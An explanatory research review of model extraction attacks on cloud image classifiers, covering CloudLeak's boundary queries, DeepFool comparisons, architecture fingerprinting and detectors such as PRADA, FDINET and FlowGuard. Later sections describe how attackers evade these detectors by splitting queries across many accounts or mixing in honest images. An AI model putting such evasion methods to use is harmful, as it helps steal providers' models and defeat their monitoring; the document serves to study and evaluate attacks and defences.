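The theoretical case for boundary queries comes from active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples to have labelled. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that an extraction attacker is especially well placed because the victim will label any input, including artificial ones that a human labeller might find meaningless.

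Suppose a victim classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1 and outputs "low" below some threshold and "high" above it. An attacker who always queries the middle of the remaining range halves that range each time, so ten queries locate the threshold to within 1/1024. With ten random queries, the nearest one on each side of the threshold is on average about 1/11 away, unless the threshold is close to 0 or 1, which leaves a gap of about 0.18. The attacker would need about 2,000 random queries to match ten chosen ones.

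*Activized Learning* gives the general rule that log₂(m) + 1 chosen labels can locate a threshold as accurately as m random ones. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the threshold as its standard example of an exponential gain, provided the labels contain no errors. For a linear boundary with d inputs and a permitted error of ε, Chandrasekaran and colleagues say a learner needs roughly d/ε labels if the examples are random and d · log(1/ε) if they are chosen, under certain assumptions about the data. They estimate that an attacker could copy most such models on Amazon's service for $0.09.

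Yu and colleagues argue that if the victim is linear and takes p inputs, p points on the boundary between two classes are enough to fix it, provided they are in general position, whereas many more random points away from the boundary would be needed. But the traffic sign substitute takes 150,528 inputs, 70 times the number of points the traffic sign budget allowed. Even in the substitute's last layer, which takes 4,096 inputs, fixing one boundary between two classes would require more points than that.

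The attacker would also have to know that the points lie on the victim's boundary, and can't tell that from a label alone. If the victim returns exact confidence scores, the attacker can recognise a boundary point but doesn't need one to copy a linear model, because solving equations from random queries is enough.

### Whose boundary the images are near

Halving works because each output from the victim determines the next query. In CloudLeak, the attacker makes a whole batch of images near the substitute's boundary before seeing the victim's output for any of them. How much these images help depends on how close the substitute's boundary is to the victim's.

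In the one-input example, if the victim's threshold is 0.60 and the substitute's is 0.40, an attacker who sends ten queries between 0.39 and 0.41 will find that the victim labels them all "low". The attacker learns only that the threshold is above about 0.41, so ten random queries would have been much more useful. If the substitute's threshold is instead 0.59, ten queries spread at random between 0.57 and 0.61 would typically narrow the victim's threshold to a range of less than 0.01. Boundary queries are therefore good for refining a substitute that is already nearly right, but a poor way to correct one that is badly wrong.

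After 430 traffic sign queries, the FeatureFool substitute was only 15.96% accurate, so its boundaries probably matched the victim's poorly. This could explain why FeatureFool's lead over random images was small at that budget and much larger at 1,290 queries. But on the emotion task, FeatureFool already led by 17.9 points at the smallest budget, so the explanation doesn't fit every task.

Other research suggests that the boundaries of well-trained models can be close together. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) measured the distance from data points to different models' boundaries. In one comparison, a logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away from the data points, and the other models' boundaries were less than 1 from that boundary in the same direction. An image moved to one model's boundary would then be much closer to another's than the unaltered image was.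 *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) plotted the boundaries of several image classifiers on the same planes and found that they aligned well, although the models' gradients were almost at right angles. Farther from the original image, the models' labels differed. These findings make CloudLeak's assumption reasonable for a good substitute and small changes, but they are weaker evidence for an early substitute with a newly added output layer.

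Freezing the early layers could also make the loop barely adaptive, a problem Yu and colleagues don't discuss. They don't say whether FeatureFool used a frozen layer, but if it did, retraining would never change the features in the triplet loss. The victim's answers could then influence later images only through the salience map or the choice of guide images. CW doesn't have this problem because its loss uses the logits, which change every time the attacker retrains the last layers.

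A frozen layer could also explain why plain feature matching did so poorly. Suppose an altered image of a daisy has almost the same features as a sunflower at the last frozen layer, but the victim, whose weights are different, still labels it a daisy. The attacker then trains the later layers to output "daisy" for sunflower features. Researchers had already used such feature collisions to poison other people's models, and here they would damage the attacker's own copy. FeatureFool would do less damage if its margin kept the image's features well short of matching the guide's. This explanation is untested, though it fits Yu and colleagues' warning about heavily altered images.

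Work on knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a student network to imitate a teacher, gives some support for boundary queries. In *Knowledge Distillation with Adversarial Samples Supporting Decision Boundary*, Heo, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained students on adversarial images near the decision boundary and report better results than with earlier methods. But a developer normally has the teacher's weights and can search for its boundary directly, while an extraction attacker has only the substitute's weights.

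Yu and colleagues could have checked their assumption fairly easily, because the victim models returned confidence scores, and an image near a model's decision boundary should receive similar scores for its two most likely classes. The paper reports neither these scores nor any other measure of how far the images lay from the victim models' boundaries.

### How strong the evidence is

The results measure accuracy, not agreement with the victim. On traffic signs, the victim was wrong on 22.07% of test images and the FeatureFool substitute on 23.95%, so the two could have agreed on anywhere from about 54% to 98% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped. Yu and colleagues say that adversarial images improved agreement, but they give no figures.

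High accuracy could also mean that the substitute learned the task from relevant images without copying much that was particular to the victim. Correia-Silva and colleagues had tested for this by training one network on the victim's labels and another on the true labels of the same images. On object classification, accuracy was 90.0% with the victim's labels and 82.1% with the true labels. On facial expressions, the two results were only 0.9 points apart. CloudLeak has no equivalent control, so it doesn't show how much the victim's answers would help an attacker who could label a few thousand images some other way.

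Yu and colleagues trained the victim models on Microsoft, Google and IBM themselves, so they knew exactly what data the models had learned from. This also made the attacker's job easier, because the attacker's images came from the same kind of public data as the victim's training set, though the researchers say they used different images. The Face++ and Clarifai models were a more realistic test. The researchers didn't have the official test data for these, so they assembled their own sets of about 1,000 images. Both the training and test images for the Clarifai filter came from GitHub, so they may have been more alike than images from separate sources.

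Yu and colleagues report one result for each setting, with no repeated runs or error ranges. That makes the differences between similar methods hard to interpret, and some figures also conflict:

- FeatureFool reached 76.05% on traffic signs with 2,150 queries in the main results but 74.25% in the comparison with earlier attacks. The lower figure would put it slightly behind CW's 74.94%.
- With 1,290 queries on the same task, the two figures are 66.91% and 62.75%.
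- The accuracy of Microsoft's flower classifier is 90.69% in the table of results and 92.01% in the text.

In the flower experiment on Google's service, FeatureFool reached 88.14% with 2,550 images and the same type of substitute, exactly as on Microsoft's service. Random images reached only 60.10%, compared with 79.22% on Microsoft's. This 19-point difference is more than twice FeatureFool's lead over random images on Microsoft's service. The two victims had similar accuracy, at 89.22% and 90.69%, and Yu and colleagues don't explain why random images did so much worse on Google's.

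In the IBM test, the substitute reached 78.43% accuracy on 83 people's faces with 2,075 queries and 83.73% with 3,320, close to the victim's 84.94%. This supports the claim that the whole attack works on another service. The test did not compare kinds of query, so it gives no evidence about how much FeatureFool contributed.

Yu and colleagues noted that they had not tested the method on classifiers that give several labels to one image, which an attacker would have to query differently. They expected it to extend to sound and text, but noted that suitable pre-trained networks may be harder to find for these, so an attacker might have to train one first.

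The researchers told Clarifai and Face++ about their findings in December 2019, and Microsoft, IBM and Google in January 2020, shortly before presenting the paper that February. Face++ replied and encouraged them to use the method to test the security of its other services.

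## Later tests of whether adversarial queries help extraction

No other group appears to have published a reimplementation of FeatureFool. Later researchers have used other attacks to test CloudLeak's broader claim that images near the substitute's decision boundary make better queries.

*Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* added images made with PGD or CW to a basic extraction attack on commercial services. Against Amazon's service, the altered images raised agreement by around 5.61% on average with the FER+ face photographs, but had mixed effects with the RAFDB ones. Against Face++, they did worse than the basic attack. In CloudLeak, however, both PGD and CW had beaten random images on a Face++ classifier. On FER+, sending only altered images gave the highest agreement, but raising their share of the queries didn't consistently help, which the paper says conflicts with CloudLeak. The two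 studies aren't directly comparable, because CloudLeak measured accuracy instead of agreement and Face++ may have changed its model between the studies. Still, the benefit evidently depends on the service and the images.

### How DeepFool makes a query

The most detailed later test uses DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016. DeepFool searches for a very small change to an image that switches its label. It needs no guide image and has no margin to set.

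Suppose the substitute gives image x the label c. For every other class j, the program computes how far the logit for c is ahead:

g_j(x) = Z_c(x) − Z_j(x)

It also computes the gradient of this lead with respect to the pixels. If the network were linear, the boundary with class j would lie at an L2 distance of g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖ from the image. The program picks the class with the smallest distance and moves the image straight towards that boundary:

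x ← x − (g_j(x) / ‖∇g_j(x)‖²) · ∇g_j(x)

For example, suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 6 with a gradient of length 3, and leads "frog" by 4 with a gradient of length 1. Dividing each lead by its gradient length gives estimated distances of 2 and 4, so the program moves the image towards "dog", although the logit for "frog" is closer. In a linear network, one step would land exactly on the boundary. Real networks are nonlinear, so the program recomputes the logits and gradients and repeats the step until the label changes. It also overshoots slightly so that the image ends just across the boundary.

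DeepFool is in some ways a more direct test of boundary queries than FeatureFool, because it uses the logits to move an input toward the classifier's actual boundary and stops once the input crosses it. However, this is still the substitute's boundary rather than the victim's.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) chose DeepFool because it had looked the most promising in an earlier comparison of attacks by Li, Yi and Zhang (2018). Li, Yi and Zhang made queries with several white-box attacks, then added active learning to choose among the queries and a diversity rule to avoid a biased sample. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning* reports that this method cut the number of queries by more than 90% and produced a substitute more than 85% similar to the victim on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those figures are for the whole method, so they don't show how much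 DeepFool contributed. The researchers also mainly wanted to fool the victim with adversarial images made on the substitute, not to copy the victim as closely as possible.

### What the 2025 comparison varied

Oliynyk and colleagues trained three victims on CIFAR-10. One was SimpleNet, which has about 5 million parameters and reached 91.76% accuracy. The other two were ResNet-34 models, with about 21 million parameters each. The one trained from scratch reached 93.61%, and the one pretrained on ImageNet reached 97.14%. All three returned only labels.

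The researchers trained 180 substitutes against each victim, one for each combination of three architectures, three image sources, five query budgets and four ways of choosing queries. The architectures were SimpleNet, trained from scratch, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, both pre-trained on ImageNet. The images came from CIFAR-10 itself, from CINIC-10 (a harder dataset with the same ten classes) or from Stable Diffusion, given prompts such as "owl photo". The budgets ran from 1,000 to 45,000 queries.

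The simplest way of choosing queries was to pick images at random. In the DeepFool version, the attacker first trains a substitute on a random set of images. In each later round, the attacker picks more images at random, uses DeepFool to make an altered copy of each, sends both to the victim, and retrains the substitute on everything collected so far. Half the queries in these rounds are unaltered, whereas CloudLeak's printed algorithm sent only altered images.

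The active learning version runs DeepFool on unlabelled images to estimate how close each one lies to the substitute's boundary, and keeps those that need the smallest change to cross it. It then picks a varied selection from these and sends them unaltered. The last version makes DeepFool-altered copies of the images that active learning selects.

### How much the choice of queries mattered

The table gives agreement with the ResNet-34 victim trained from scratch. Except in the last row, the researchers chose the images at random.

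| Substitute | Images | 1,000 queries | 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 | 82.5% | 93.4% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | CIFAR-10 | 78.7% | 93.5% |
| SimpleNet, from scratch | CIFAR-10 | 51.0% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | CINIC-10 | 71.5% | 89.6% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | Generated | 66.3% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-18, pre-trained | Generated, with DeepFool copies | 65.8% | 78.2% |

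With 1,000 queries, the pre-trained ResNet-18 was over 31 points ahead of SimpleNet. The two models differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of each. Pre-training probably accounts for most of the gap, because SimpleNet nearly caught up when it had enough images. The source of the images made a 16-point difference at both the smallest and largest budgets. Adding DeepFool copies raised or lowered agreement by less than one point.

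Oliynyk and colleagues give the full results of each method only for generated images and ResNet-18. Averaging their figures over the three victims gives these changes in agreement, in percentage points, compared with random choice:

| Queries | DeepFool copies | Active learning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −2.1 |
| 5,000 | −1.8 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | −0.4 | +4.5 | +2.5 |
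| 20,000 | +0.7 | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| 45,000 | +0.1 | – | +0.8 |

The last entry for active learning is missing because a budget of 45,000 uses every available image. DeepFool copies lowered agreement in nine of the fifteen settings, including all five with SimpleNet as the victim. Active learning raised it in nine of twelve settings. The researchers conclude that choosing queries carefully helps from about 10,000 queries, and that with fewer, the substitute hasn't learned enough to rank images well. All of CloudLeak's main experiments used far fewer than 10,000 queries.

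Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. When images were chosen at random, agreement with the pre-trained victim fell from 72.1% at 5,000 queries to 69.2% at 20,000. More images should have raised agreement, so swings of about three points evidently occur for reasons other than the number of queries. Active learning's 4.5-point gain on that victim at 20,000 queries is partly due to the unusually low 69.2% baseline.

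Query selection helped even less with real images. To compare their attack with earlier ones, the researchers use scores that include query selection, apparently from whichever method did best. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, with budgets of up to 20,000 queries, those scores are 0.5 to 1.7 points of agreement above random choice for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 images. Picking the best method after seeing the results overstates the gain.

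### Why the DeepFool images helped so little

One likely reason is that each copy takes the place of a new picture, so a given budget covers only a little over half as many different pictures. That matters most at small budgets, where the DeepFool version did worst.

The attacker may also have learned little from the copies. In a separate test, DeepFool images made on the substitutes fooled the victims only 0% to 16% of the time. The researchers suggest that the changes are too small to have much effect on another network. If the same was true during extraction, the attacker usually used two queries on nearly identical pictures and got the same label from the victim for both.

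Such an answer still has some use, because it shows that the substitute's boundary is in the wrong place and pushes that boundary outwards. But the process then resembles adversarial training, which can make a network more robust without making it more accurate on ordinary images, as the tests of triplet defences showed.

Active learning worked better. It also concentrates on images near the substitute's boundary, but every image it sends is a different, unaltered picture. This suggests that altering images may hurt extraction more than being near the boundary helps, although the active learning version also selected for variety, which could explain part of its lead.

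The DeepFool results show that an image isn't necessarily a good query just because it lies near the substitute's boundary. But none of these tests refutes CloudLeak. FeatureFool and CW can push an image further across the boundary than DeepFool does, so their images may more often change the victim's answer. CloudLeak also used larger photographs, and its victims returned confidence scores.

*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) also supports the importance of pre-training. It compared substitutes that started from two kinds of self-supervised training, in which a network learns from unlabelled images. After 4,000 queries with images unlike the victim's training data, a substitute pre-trained with MoCo agreed with the victim on 81.94% of test images, and one pre-trained with SimCLR agreed on 71.85%. Changing the starting network made a difference of about ten percentage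 points, more than any way of choosing queries did in the 2025 comparison.

### Copying the task or copying the victim

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured how well the substitutes reproduced the victims' mistakes. When the victim was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a substitute with the same architecture and 45,000 CIFAR-10 queries matched 98.4% of the victim's correct answers but only 21.1% of its mistakes. For the other two victims, the substitutes matched 43.6% and 51.4% of the mistakes.

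That substitute was also more accurate than its victim (96.67% versus 93.61%) because it started from better weights. High accuracy, the only measure CloudLeak reported, is therefore weak evidence of close copying.

Because substitutes learn the victim's mistakes so poorly, the researchers argue that the victim's accuracy limits agreement. This fits their results well, but the limit isn't strict, since one ResNet-34 substitute reached 91.95% agreement with the SimpleNet victim, which was 91.76% accurate.

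The choice of test images can distort measured agreement even more. A substitute trained on 1,000 generated images agreed with the from-scratch ResNet-34 on 91.2% of other generated images, but on only 66.3% of CIFAR-10 test images. An attacker who had only generated images would have greatly overestimated how well the copy matched the victim. CINIC-10 images gave an underestimate instead, because they are harder than the victim's own images.

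### Why published attacks are hard to compare

CloudLeak claimed an advantage over earlier attacks as well as over random images. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, examined 47 papers on the extraction of image classifiers and concluded that few of the attacks can be compared fairly. They group attacks by what the attacker knows:

- **Images.** The attacker may have images from the same distribution as the victim's training data, other images of the same kind of subject, unrelated images, or no real images at all.
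- **Outputs.** The victim may return labels, confidence scores, or explanations of its predictions.
- **Architecture.** The substitute may have the same architecture as the victim or a different one.

These choices give 24 combinations, and the researchers consider a comparison fair only between papers with the same combination. The most common combination has at most 11 papers, and a quarter of the combinations have none.

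The kind of output a classifier returns can by itself make a large difference to the substitute's accuracy. *Attackers Can Do Better* lists an attack by Atli and colleagues that used 100,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The substitute reached 88.2% accuracy when the classifier returned confidence scores and 53.6% when it returned only labels.

*I Stolenly Swear* lists CloudLeak as an attack that uses confidence scores, and the attacks by Papernot and colleagues and by Correia-Silva and colleagues as using only labels. If that is right, CloudLeak's lead over those attacks could come from the extra information in the scores instead of better queries. Yu and colleagues don't make clear whether they trained on the scores, so the size of this effect is unknown. This doesn't affect their comparison of the five kinds of query, which all went to the same victim models.

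Even the categories are hard to apply. *I Stolenly Swear* lists CloudLeak under both original data and other images of the same subject, while *Attackers Can Do Better*, by three of the same researchers, lists it only under the second. Researchers differ on whether original data means only the victim's training images or any images from the same distribution. CloudLeak's attackers used different images from the same kind of public dataset, so either label is defensible.

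Papers also leave out information needed to correct for such differences. Only 18 of the 47 report whether the substitute was pre-trained, and only 7 report this for the victim. None of the three usual measures (accuracy, agreement and transferability) appears in every paper. Transferability is especially hard to compare because the largest permitted change to the image ranges from 0.01 in one paper to 0.90 in another.

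CloudLeak does better than many papers on some of these points. It names its pre-trained networks, compares altered images with unaltered ones, and reports what the queries cost. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend testing on real services and cite CloudLeak as an example. But they warn that providers may change their models without notice and usually keep their training data secret, so such tests can't replace controlled ones.

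### Altered queries to an encrypted classifier

Some services use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server run a classifier on a customer's image without decrypting it, so only the customer can read the image and the answer. Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues point out in *Model Stealing Attacks On FHE-based Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning through Adversarial Examples* that this also hides extraction. The server can't see that someone has altered an image or sent many similar ones, so the attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small.

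They tested this on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and returns only labels. The attacker starts with 1,000 correctly labelled digits and adds a fixed amount to their pixel values. Unlike the attacks above, this method uses no gradients and doesn't search for a boundary. The researchers made ten batches of 1,000 altered images, with a larger change in each, and trained a substitute after adding each batch.

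Changing only the pixels that form the digit worked best. The substitute reached 88% accuracy after four batches, compared with at most 85% when the attacker changed the background too. The abstract reports 5,000 queries and a 7% loss of accuracy. The experiment used 4,000 queries plus 1,000 images that already had labels, and the paper gives the substitute's accuracy as both 88% and 89%. The victim's accuracy was 96%, but the researchers measured it on the test set and the substitute's on the victim's training set, so the difference is approximate.

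This is weak evidence that altered images help. Chaturvedi and colleagues report no results for a substitute trained on the 1,000 labelled digits alone, and even a simple network can learn a good deal about handwritten digits from that many examples. They also report no comparison with 4,000 new, unaltered digits. The experiment does show that encryption doesn't stop a customer from collecting answers and training on them. Adding altered images to the victim's own training data didn't stop extraction either, as substitutes then reached 89% and 90%.

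### Identifying the network behind a service

Adversarial images can also help identify the victim's architecture without producing a copy of the victim. In *Stealing the Invisible*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024) used them to work out which public network a developer had started from. Different networks often give the same adversarial image different wrong labels, so the pattern of labels over several images can point to a particular architecture.

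The pattern also varies between models that share an architecture but have different weights. To allow for this, the researchers trained ten versions of each of 27 public networks and recorded the typical confidence scores for the top classes as well as the predicted label. They also measured response times to narrow down the candidates. On CIFAR-10 models, they identified the network correctly 88.8% of the time with fewer than 20 queries.

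Wang and colleagues had earlier used specially made images to identify public networks, but only where the developer had retrained the last layer alone. Shukla and colleagues aimed to handle models whose weights vary much more. Their attacker, however, has images from the same distribution as the victim's training data. Response times may also be less informative when a service runs on varied hardware or under a changing load.

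Knowing the public network could help an attacker more than choosing better queries. It is the main thing an attacker needs for feature matching against a frozen extractor. It could also help with extraction, since Oliynyk and colleagues found that substitutes do better when their training resembles the victim's. With 45,000 generated images, a SimpleNet trained from scratch reached 68% agreement with each of the two victims trained from scratch but 51% with the pre-trained one.

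### Query limits and language models

How much these results matter in practice depends on how many queries an attacker can make. *I Stolenly Swear* cites a survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues (2024), in which outsiders couldn't query most deployed models. Some of the others allowed fewer than 1,000 queries or fewer than 100, although unlimited access was the second most common answer. Most published experiments used between 10,000 and 50,000 queries. CloudLeak's query budgets were much closer to the limits practitioners reported, but in the DeepFool tests, altered images helped least at small budgets.

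It is unclear how far the image results apply to language models. Nearly half of the 97 extraction papers that Oliynyk and colleagues collected concern image classifiers, and they consider work on other kinds of model too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate it. They cite Gudibande and colleagues, who tried to imitate ChatGPT by fine-tuning open language models. The copies learned ChatGPT's style but were much less reliable on facts.

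The case for boundary queries is also weaker for text. An attacker can change a pixel value by a tiny amount, but can't do the same to a word. A classifier's label shows only which side of a boundary an image is on, so it makes sense to choose images whose label is uncertain. A language model returns a whole passage, and even an ordinary prompt gives the attacker many words to train on, so sending many ordinary prompts is a more natural way to copy it than using adversarial inputs. This argument is based on how the models work, and the image experiments provide no evidence about what attackers actually send.

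## Detecting extraction queries

A provider sees every query an extraction attacker sends, so it can look for signs of an attack and step in before the attacker finishes the substitute model. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) looked for these signs in the distances between one client's queries. Later detectors compare the queries' features with those of the victim's training data, or look for groups of accounts that behave alike.

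### How PRADA works

PRADA tracks each client separately. When a client sends a new image, PRADA compares it with the client's earlier images that the victim model gave the same label, and records the distance to the nearest one. For images, this is the L2 distance between pixels, not features. If the new image is at distances of 12, 9 and 14 from three earlier images with the same label, PRADA records 9.

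The program compares each new image with only some of the client's earlier images, which it stores in a separate set for each label. A new image joins the set for its label if its distance from its nearest stored neighbour exceeds the mean of the distances in that set minus their standard deviation. For example, if the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, the distance must be more than 8.

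Once a client has more than 100 recorded distances, the program drops any that are over three standard deviations from the mean. It then checks how closely the rest fit a Gaussian distribution, using the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean, and the aᵢ are fixed weights that reflect how a sorted Gaussian sample should be spaced. W is close to 1 for a good fit and lower for a poor one. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ, so a higher δ is stricter.

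This example uses five made-up distances per client, although the real program would wait for more. The weights are about −0.665, −0.241, 0, 0.241 and 0.665. The first client's distances are 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The numerator is (0.665 × 4 + 0.241 × 2)², or about 9.9, and the denominator is 10, so W is 0.99. The second client's distances are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10. The numerator is (0.665 × 8)², or about 28.3, and the denominator is 51.2, so W is 0.55. With δ at 0.95, only the second client sets off the alarm.

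The extraction attack by Papernot and colleagues tends to produce distances like the second client's. It changes every pixel value of an image by the same amount λ, so the changed copy lies λ√n from its original, where n is the number of pixel values. For a digit of 28 by 28 pixels and a λ of 0.1, the distance is 2.8 for every copy, unless some pixel values reach the limit of their range before changing by the full λ.

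Juuti and colleagues justify the Gaussian test by noting that the distance between two random points in a box is close to Gaussian. But PRADA records the distance to the nearest of many images, and the smallest of many Gaussian values does not follow a Gaussian distribution. The evidence for the test is therefore mainly experimental, and a provider has to use honest queries to set δ for each service.

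### What PRADA detected

Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on a digit classifier (MNIST) and a traffic sign classifier (GTSRB). They ran the line-search attack of Tramèr and colleagues, the attack of Papernot and colleagues, and two of their own, T-RND and COLOR. The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA detected it.

| Attack | Digits, δ = 0.95 | Digits, δ = 0.96 | Signs, δ = 0.87 | Signs, δ = 0.90 | Signs, δ = 0.94 |
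|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| COLOR | not run | not run | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Line search | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
| Rate of false alarms | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The PRADA paper claims that its detector catches all earlier extraction attacks without false alarms. The table supports this for the two earlier attacks tested, although the line-search attack had sent over half of its 10,000 queries before PRADA detected it. The claim doesn't cover the paper's own T-RND attack, which PRADA missed on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds.

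At the strictest traffic sign threshold, PRADA detected T-RND, but its false-alarm rate of 0.1% excludes one group of honest clients. These clients sent several pictures of the same sign taken from a decreasing distance, as a self-driving car might. They caused many false alarms at this threshold because pictures of one sign are much closer to each other than to pictures of other signs, so the distances between queries do not look like a Gaussian sample. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting. They also counted false alarms per block of 50 queries, so at a rate of 0.6%, a client who sends 6,000 images would average 0.7 blocks with a false alarm.

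Yu and colleagues tested PRADA on the altered images they had used in CloudLeak. Whether and how soon it raised an alarm depended on the threshold, the kind of query and, for FeatureFool, the margin M. On traffic signs, PRADA detected every kind of query after 110 images with the stricter of two thresholds, about 5% of the largest budget on that task, but missed several kinds with the looser one.

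An early alarm is useful only if honest clients don't set it off. Yu and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.91 for traffic signs and 0.80 for flowers gave no false alarms on natural images. All the thresholds in their results are higher than these, so PRADA missed some attacks even at settings where honest clients might have triggered it. They report that raising the threshold increased the false alarm rate to as much as 93%. They don't give the rate for each threshold, so we can't tell whether any setting would have caught the attacks without too many false alarms.

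PRADA also has trouble detecting attacks that use unaltered photographs. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who queried a CIFAR-10 classifier with pictures from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with different classes. The distances between these queries had nearly the same distribution as those between an honest client's queries.

### DefenseNet

Yu and colleagues proposed their own detector, DefenseNet, which checks each query separately. It passes the image through a network, takes the hidden layers' outputs as features, and uses a mixture model to describe their distribution. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then labels the query as honest or adversarial. DefenseNet resembles the face recognition detectors that tracked a photograph's features at 16 points in the network.

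They report an average detection rate of up to 91% but no false-alarm rate, and the detection rate means little without one. Suppose 100 of 10,000 queries come from an attacker and the detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It would catch 91 attack queries and flag 495 honest ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. They also don't report testing DefenseNet against an attacker who knows about it.

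Even a perfect detector of altered images would not have stopped the extraction in CloudLeak. Substitutes trained on unaltered images from the same domain were already fairly accurate, and DefenseNet checks for signs of alteration, which those images lack.

### FDINET

Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, compare each query with the victim's training data. For every class, their program chooses K training images that the victim classifies with high confidence, which they call anchors. If the victim labels a query x as class c, the program computes

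‖φ_l(x) − φ_l(a_j)‖₂

for every anchor a_j of that class at each of L layers. These K × L distances make up the feature distortion index. For CIFAR-10, they used 100 anchors and five layers, so the index has 500 numbers.

A small network takes the index as input and outputs a yes-or-no judgement on the query. Yao and colleagues trained it to distinguish the victim's training images from those of another dataset. Because a single judgement is unreliable, the detector takes a batch of queries from one client and raises an alarm if the share it flags is above a threshold. For CIFAR-10 and batches of 50, the threshold was 0.47, so the detector would raise an alarm if it flagged at least 24 of the 50 images.

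The FDINET paper cites CloudLeak but does not test FeatureFool. It tests six other attacks. JBA (the method of Papernot and colleagues) and T-RND alter images, Knockoff and ActiveThief send ordinary images from other datasets, and DFME and DaST generate images with a neural network. The paper compares FDINET with PRADA and with SEAT, an older detector that measures how similar queries are using an encoder trained on adversarial images. The table shows the lowest and highest share of attack batches detected across four datasets, with 500 queries per batch.

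| Attack | FDINET | PRADA | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| JBA | 88–95% | 97–100% | 69–91% |
| T-RND | 87–96% | 97–100% | 73–90% |
| Knockoff | 90–100% | 0–28% | 0–65% |
| ActiveThief | 80–95% | 1–39% | 0–63% |
| DFME | 100% | 1–30% | 75–89% |
| DaST | 100% | 9–34% | 77–90% |

At this batch size, PRADA did slightly better than FDINET on altered images, the kind CloudLeak used, but its false alarm rate was between 1% and 36% in nearly every test, while FDINET raised no false alarms. FDINET did clearly better on the other four attacks. With batches of 50, it still detected 80% to 100%, with at most 4.1% false alarms. PRADA detected nothing at that size, but its published version doesn't start testing until it has over 100 distances.

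The results for Knockoff and ActiveThief probably overstate how well FDINET detects these attacks. On three of the four tasks, the "other dataset" used to train the detector also supplied the attackers' images, although the two sets of images didn't overlap. A provider wouldn't normally know which dataset an attacker would choose.

Yao and colleagues also tried to identify accounts that work together. They simulated 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were running the same attack. They used a statistical test to compare the average indexes of the two clients in each pair, and counted the pair as colluding if the test found no significant difference. They report over 91% accuracy, but their formula leaves it unclear whether this covers all pairs or only the colluding ones. If it covers all pairs, the figure is weak, because even with 20 colluders only 190 of the 4,950 pairs are colluding, and a program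 that never reported collusion would be right 96% of the time. Each client sent 50,000 queries, about 20 times CloudLeak's largest budget on its main tasks, so the results are little evidence of how well the method works on accounts that each send a few dozen.

In one test, an attacker who knew the detector changed each query so that its features on a public network moved towards those of an image from the victim's training set. Sabour and colleagues used the same objective for feature adversaries, so this is the closest the study comes to testing FeatureFool. Detection stayed at 84.5% or higher for the two attacks that alter images and the two that generate them. For Knockoff on CIFAR-10, it fell from at least 80% to 51.3% with one public network and 32.1% with another. Yao and colleagues call the decrease for such attacks slight, which these figures don't support.

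In a second test, the attacker added honest images to each batch until FDINET no longer raised an alarm, which took 2.5 to 5.8 times as many queries in total. Juuti and colleagues had estimated that evading PRADA would take about 4 to 11 times as many. Such increases matter more when queries are expensive or limited, but CloudLeak's most expensive main attack cost $7.65, and 5.8 times that is about $44.

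### Attacks spread over many accounts

PRADA analyzes each client's queries separately, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker with enough accounts could evade it. *FlowGuard* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with MAZE and DisGUIDE, two attacks that generate their query images. With 200 queries from one client, PRADA detected 84% of MAZE queries and 83% of DisGUIDE queries, without false alarms. When the same number of queries came from 100 clients, it detected none, as expected, because each client sent only about two images.

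FDINET detected every DisGUIDE query in both settings but only about half of the MAZE queries, and it flagged 53% of honest images. This false-alarm rate is far higher than those Yao and colleagues reported, but they counted batches, while Schwarzer and colleagues counted single images. Yao and colleagues' figures suggest that FDINET flagged up to about a third of individual honest CIFAR-10 images, and the batch threshold kept these errors from raising false alarms. The remaining difference may come from the implementation.

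Schwarzer and colleagues proposed FlowGuard, a detector that ignores which account sent a query. It uses a generative model trained on honest images to estimate how likely each incoming image is, and blocks those below a set likelihood. FlowGuard caught 96.5% of MAZE queries and all DisGUIDE queries, however many accounts sent them, but it also blocked 17% of honest images. The test used one run per condition, and all the attack images were generated from noise. FeatureFool uses slightly altered photographs, which are much closer to honest data, so these results are a poor guide to how well FlowGuard would detect it.

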